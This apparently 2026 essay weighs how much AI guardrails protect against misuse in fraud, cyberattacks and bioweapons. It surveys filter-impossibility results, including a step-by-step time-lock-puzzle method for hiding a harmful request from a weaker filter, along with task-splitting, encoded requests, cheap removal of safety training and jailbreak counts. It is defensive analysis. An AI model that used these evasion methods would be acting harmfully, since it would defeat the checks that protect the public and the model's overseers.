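Companies keep releasing stronger models without an agreed test of their guardrails, so they and their regulators have to judge how much protection guardrails can provide against misuse. Developers could also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training, restrict who gets the model, or slow down, and society could get better at withstanding attacks.

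### The case for guardrails

In his November essay, Amodei argued that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic, grants that for today's systems "safeguards do solve most of the problems", though he calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

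The main practical advantage of guardrails is that a developer can change them without retraining the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes filters as much cheaper and easier to deploy than retraining, especially when someone finds a jailbreak after release. Anthropic used this flexibility in 2026 to add a classifier to Fable 5 in June and loosen another in August.

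Guardrails also leave most uses of a model available. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than almost any human expert at exploiting software flaws, but that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". They are the same model, so without guardrails Anthropic would have had to either sell those abilities to everyone or limit the model to very few customers.

Effort spent on guardrails measurably raises attackers' costs. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost of breaking leading models' guardrails varied more than a hundredfold in FAR.AI's July tests.

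Finally, a company that runs the model on its own servers can learn from attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude has flagged misuse in its own conversations since June, and that this has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

### Attackers need only one success

A developer who stops 999 attempts at misuse and misses one may still have failed, and an attacker who can keep trying without penalty will usually get through eventually.

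But attackers can rarely try without risk on a hosted service, because each attempt leaves a record and can lead to a ban. A long attack also gives the developer many chances to notice it. If an intrusion takes 20 steps and each has an independent 5% chance of alerting the developer, the attacker finishes unnoticed only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time.

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) explains why judging an account is easier than judging a request. An investigator can look at hundreds of queries together, take time over them, and use an actual attack as evidence of the user's intent.

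This reply works well for slow operations by people who can't easily replace their accounts, but less well for stolen keys and very fast attacks. It is weakest in biology, where banning a user the next morning wouldn't take back a crucial answer.

### No filter can catch every harmful request

Several theoretical results show that perfect filtering is impossible. How much they matter in practice depends on their assumptions.

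Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can correctly identify whether every program a model might write is malicious. They rely on Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, which shows that when the behaviour of some programs has a given property and that of others doesn't, no algorithm can always tell which programs have it. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but note that antivirus researchers still find the problem very hard.

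A second argument in the paper covers texts of limited length. Suppose a user can have the model write its answer in any code, and the filter sees only the coded answer. Any allowed text could then be the coded form of a forbidden one, so the filter has to block everything or nothing.

Glukhov and colleagues' result depends on the assumption that the filter never sees the request. They acknowledge that the result wouldn't cover a method that examines requests and answers together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. They also assume that the model can apply any code without error, but the disguises that beat Anthropic's older classifiers made the model noticeably worse at science.

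Their last argument is that attackers can split a task across conversations. Even perfect judgment of each answer on its own would miss such a task, though the attacker has to know how the pieces fit together. They conclude that companies should treat misuse as a security problem, using access controls and monitoring users. The leading companies have since adopted both measures.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to study filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. It works like this:

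1. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle. The result looks like a random number.
2. The attacker generates an ordinary-looking prompt, such as a request for a poem, using that number in place of the random choices that normally vary a model's wording.
3. The filter reads the prompt. It doesn't have enough computing time to open the puzzle, or even to tell that there is one.
4. The model recovers the number, opens the puzzle and answers the hidden request.

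For any filter that runs much faster than the model, the result is

P(filter blocks a disguised prompt) ≈ P(filter blocks a harmless prompt).

A filter that blocks 1% of harmless prompts would therefore block only about 1% of disguised harmful ones, and making it stricter would raise both rates equally.

The assumed gap in computing power between filter and model is realistic. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) points out that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that harmless prompts vary a lot, and that the filter can't see inside the model.

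The least realistic assumption is that the model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds in them. The theorem shows that such a model could exist, but the 2025 version of the paper concedes that the model's behaviour may be contrived. No developer has a reason to build one. Still, attackers already use a cruder form of the same idea when they write requests in codes or riddles that the model understands but the filter doesn't.

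Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter on answers can fail, even with more computing power than the model, when the harm is hard to recognise. For example, a business plan might cut costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The result matters less for misuse, because someone who wants a working exploit usually wants an answer whose purpose is clear.

These theorems support guardrails that either work inside the model or match its ability. Anthropic's probe is the first kind, since it reads the model's internal activations, though it needs little computing power. Self-assessment is the second kind, because the model judges itself. The theorems don't guarantee that either method works.

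*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) states the limit most precisely. If a model can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every allowed one only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it. A rule against listed phrases is decidable, but a rule against text that causes harm when run as a program is not. Every filter for an undecidable rule makes infinitely many mistakes.

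A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them extremely rarely. For example, a filter that failed only on texts longer than a million pages would make infinitely many mistakes, but no customer would ever see one. The paper's theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate, and the paper says, "None of this shows that guardrails are ineffective".

Its practical advice is more useful than the impossibility result. A monitor that can observe and stop every action an agent takes can enforce a list of forbidden actions exactly. This is a good theoretical reason to prefer fixed rules on tool calls wherever they suit the task, as long as no action bypasses the monitor.

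For rules about meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend stating how many errors are tolerable, under what use and against which attacker. An auditor could check the promise that "testers with a week and no inside knowledge get at most one answer in a thousand", but not the promise that "our model never helps with weapons".

### Harm depends on context the model can't see

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a better filter wouldn't solve the problem, because it would often lack the information it needs. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. "Phishing emails are just regular emails", they write, and the malicious part is on a web page that the model never receives. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary ones too.

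They make similar points about disinformation and biology. Disinformation can consist entirely of true statements in a misleading order. Most questions from someone making a biological weapon would concern ordinary laboratory work, so only a model that refused all bioengineering requests could be guaranteed not to help.

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

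Fable 5's biology screen supports part of the essay's argument, because professional virologists still can't use the model for much of their work. But Anthropic rewrote the screen in August, and the new version let through most of the requests the old one had caught, so a developer can separate more of biology from weapons work than the essay implies.

Agents also have more context than the chatbots of 2024. An agent that runs a whole phishing campaign writes the email, builds the fake login page and handles the stolen passwords, so the malicious purpose is fairly obvious. An attacker can still hide that purpose by splitting up the job, and developers use identity checks and account-level monitoring to counter this.

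So the objection is right about single requests but weaker against guardrails that cover whole accounts. It is still mostly right about bulk fraud, because the attacker needs only ordinary text from the model.

### An attacker can use another model

Guardrails at a leading company stop mattering for a particular harm once an unguarded model is good enough to cause it. Removing guardrails from a downloaded model has been cheap for years. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of several Llama models for under $200.

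The attacker's other model could also be a closed one. FAR.AI's automated search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With experts steering the search, the numbers rose to 385 and 231. FAR.AI warns that a terrorist whom one model refuses could "shop around" for another. It adds that methods already in use at other companies would have prevented these jailbreaks, so this gap is much easier to close than the one that open-weight models create.

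Starting from the same problem, Stein-Perlman (2025) concludes instead in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that a company's guardrails only need to stop its model from adding to what attackers can already get from open-weight, stolen or poorly guarded models. This makes the job easier. Stein-Perlman also considers misuse of hosted models a smaller problem than theft of model weights.

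That standard is sensible for one company but risky for a whole industry. If every company requires only that its releases be no worse than what is already available, one careless release lowers the requirement for all of them.

The best reply to the objection is that even a temporary advantage gives defenders time to patch software. For scam emails, though, the advantage is already gone, because weak models write them well enough.

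### False assurance

Guardrails could also make the public less safe if having them leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. According to Stein-Perlman, AI companies justified their releases until about May 2025 by saying their models lacked dangerous abilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their strongest models might have dangerous biology skills, but that guardrails made the models safe enough.

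Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and OpenAI had given decent evidence for this, DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing, and xAI's claims were dubious. He said some companies' protections seemed adequate if enabled, but warned that outsiders couldn't tell whether they were always on. He was right to worry, since Anthropic's bioweapons filters weren't running on contractor traffic at the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that one reason the belief in a safe model persists is that "it would be convenient for everyone if it were true". Companies would know when they could release a model, researchers would have a technical problem to solve, and courts would know whom to blame.

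Safety policies gave companies another way to relax their guardrails. In the versions Stein-Perlman quotes, Anthropic and OpenAI reserved the right to lower their required guardrails if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. DeepMind said its adoption of guardrails might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival and to announce the change, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent guardrails from gradually weakening.

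However, a guardrail requirement can delay a release as well as justify one. Clifford predicted that unreliable guardrails could become a bottleneck for dangerous models, and Anthropic's release pause in November is an example. Companies also might not hold models back if guardrails didn't exist. Under commercial pressure, some would probably release them with less protection.

This dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what companies would have done without guardrails. The risk of false assurance is greatest when a company decides for itself, after building a model, that its guardrails are good enough. Setting the tolerable error rate in advance and letting outsiders check the running system would reduce that risk considerably.

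### What the alternatives would add

A guardrail does nothing once an attacker gets past it or switches to another model, so alternatives to guardrails are most valuable where they still help in those cases.

**Withholding knowledge from training** protects a model even after someone downloads it, and a jailbreak can't extract facts that the model never learned. But as Clifford notes, a developer can do this only before training. If the developer removes too much, it can't fix the mistake with a quick update, and legitimate researchers lose the knowledge too.

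Agents weaken this protection because they can search the web for what they don't know. Models may also develop dangerous skills from harmless material, as Anthropic's test on virus shells suggests. Filtering is still worth doing for the most dangerous biology, where it slows attackers down.

**Restricting release**, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, reduces the number of people who can attempt misuse, but it also denies the model's benefits to everyone without access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models can undermine the safety it is supposed to protect, and recommends combining partial measures such as tests before release, staged release and watermarks.

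Restricting a model also works only if its weights are secure, because anyone who steals them can run it without guardrails. The research organisation RAND grades security against such theft from SL1 to SL5. In 2025, Stein-Perlman thought that models at the time needed SL3 and that real assurance needed SL5. He credited Google DeepMind with SL2 and guessed that OpenAI was slightly above that level.

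**Strengthening society's defences** works whichever model the attacker used. Narayanan and Kapoor think most protection against misuse should come from these defences. They consider email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses better protection against phishing than any model's refusal to help. For hacking, the equivalent is finding and patching flaws before attackers can use them.

Companies that make DNA to order can check who each customer is and compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms. This screening catches people at a step where they need a physical product, so an AI system's help with planning doesn't get them past it. It works only if nearly all suppliers take part, and it may miss a newly designed sequence that doesn't resemble any of the known ones.

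These defences are slow to build, and much of the cost falls on people who don't profit from AI. They can also conflict with guardrails. Amer and colleagues warn that guardrails that block harmless information may keep people from finding a remedy, as Hugging Face found during its breach.

**Slowing development** gives all the other measures time to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He now thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He mainly wants to use the time to prevent models from acting against human intentions, but the extra time would also help against misuse.

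Slowing down doesn't reduce misuse of models already on sale, and it helps much less if only one company does it. Amodei himself considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic is delaying its next training run by a matter of weeks. That might be long enough to finish a classifier, but it is far too short to fix the world's software or get every DNA supplier to screen its orders.

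### Fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons

Guardrails tend to work best against the most harmful kinds of misuse, because developers can strictly block pathogen recipes but can hardly tell a scam message from ordinary mail.

| Harm | How far to rely on guardrails | Why | What else is needed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A little | Weak models are good enough, and single messages look harmless. Banning accounts still raises costs for bulk scammers | Email scanners and banks' checks on payments |
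| Cyberattack | A lot, but only for a limited time | The strongest models add real ability, and long operations give developers time to detect them. Open-weight models may catch up within a year, and strict screens also block defenders | Fast patching, with early access for vetted defenders |
| Biological weapon | Heavily against novices, but never as the only protection | Strict blocking inconveniences few people. Skilled groups can keep trying, and one success could kill very many people | DNA screening, filtered training data, and holding back models whose guardrails aren't ready |

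The cyberattack rating is the most likely to change soon. If someone releases an open-weight model that writes exploits as well as Mythos 5.1 does, guardrails on hosted models will add little protection against attackers who have the hardware to run it, and screens that block defenders will be much harder to justify.
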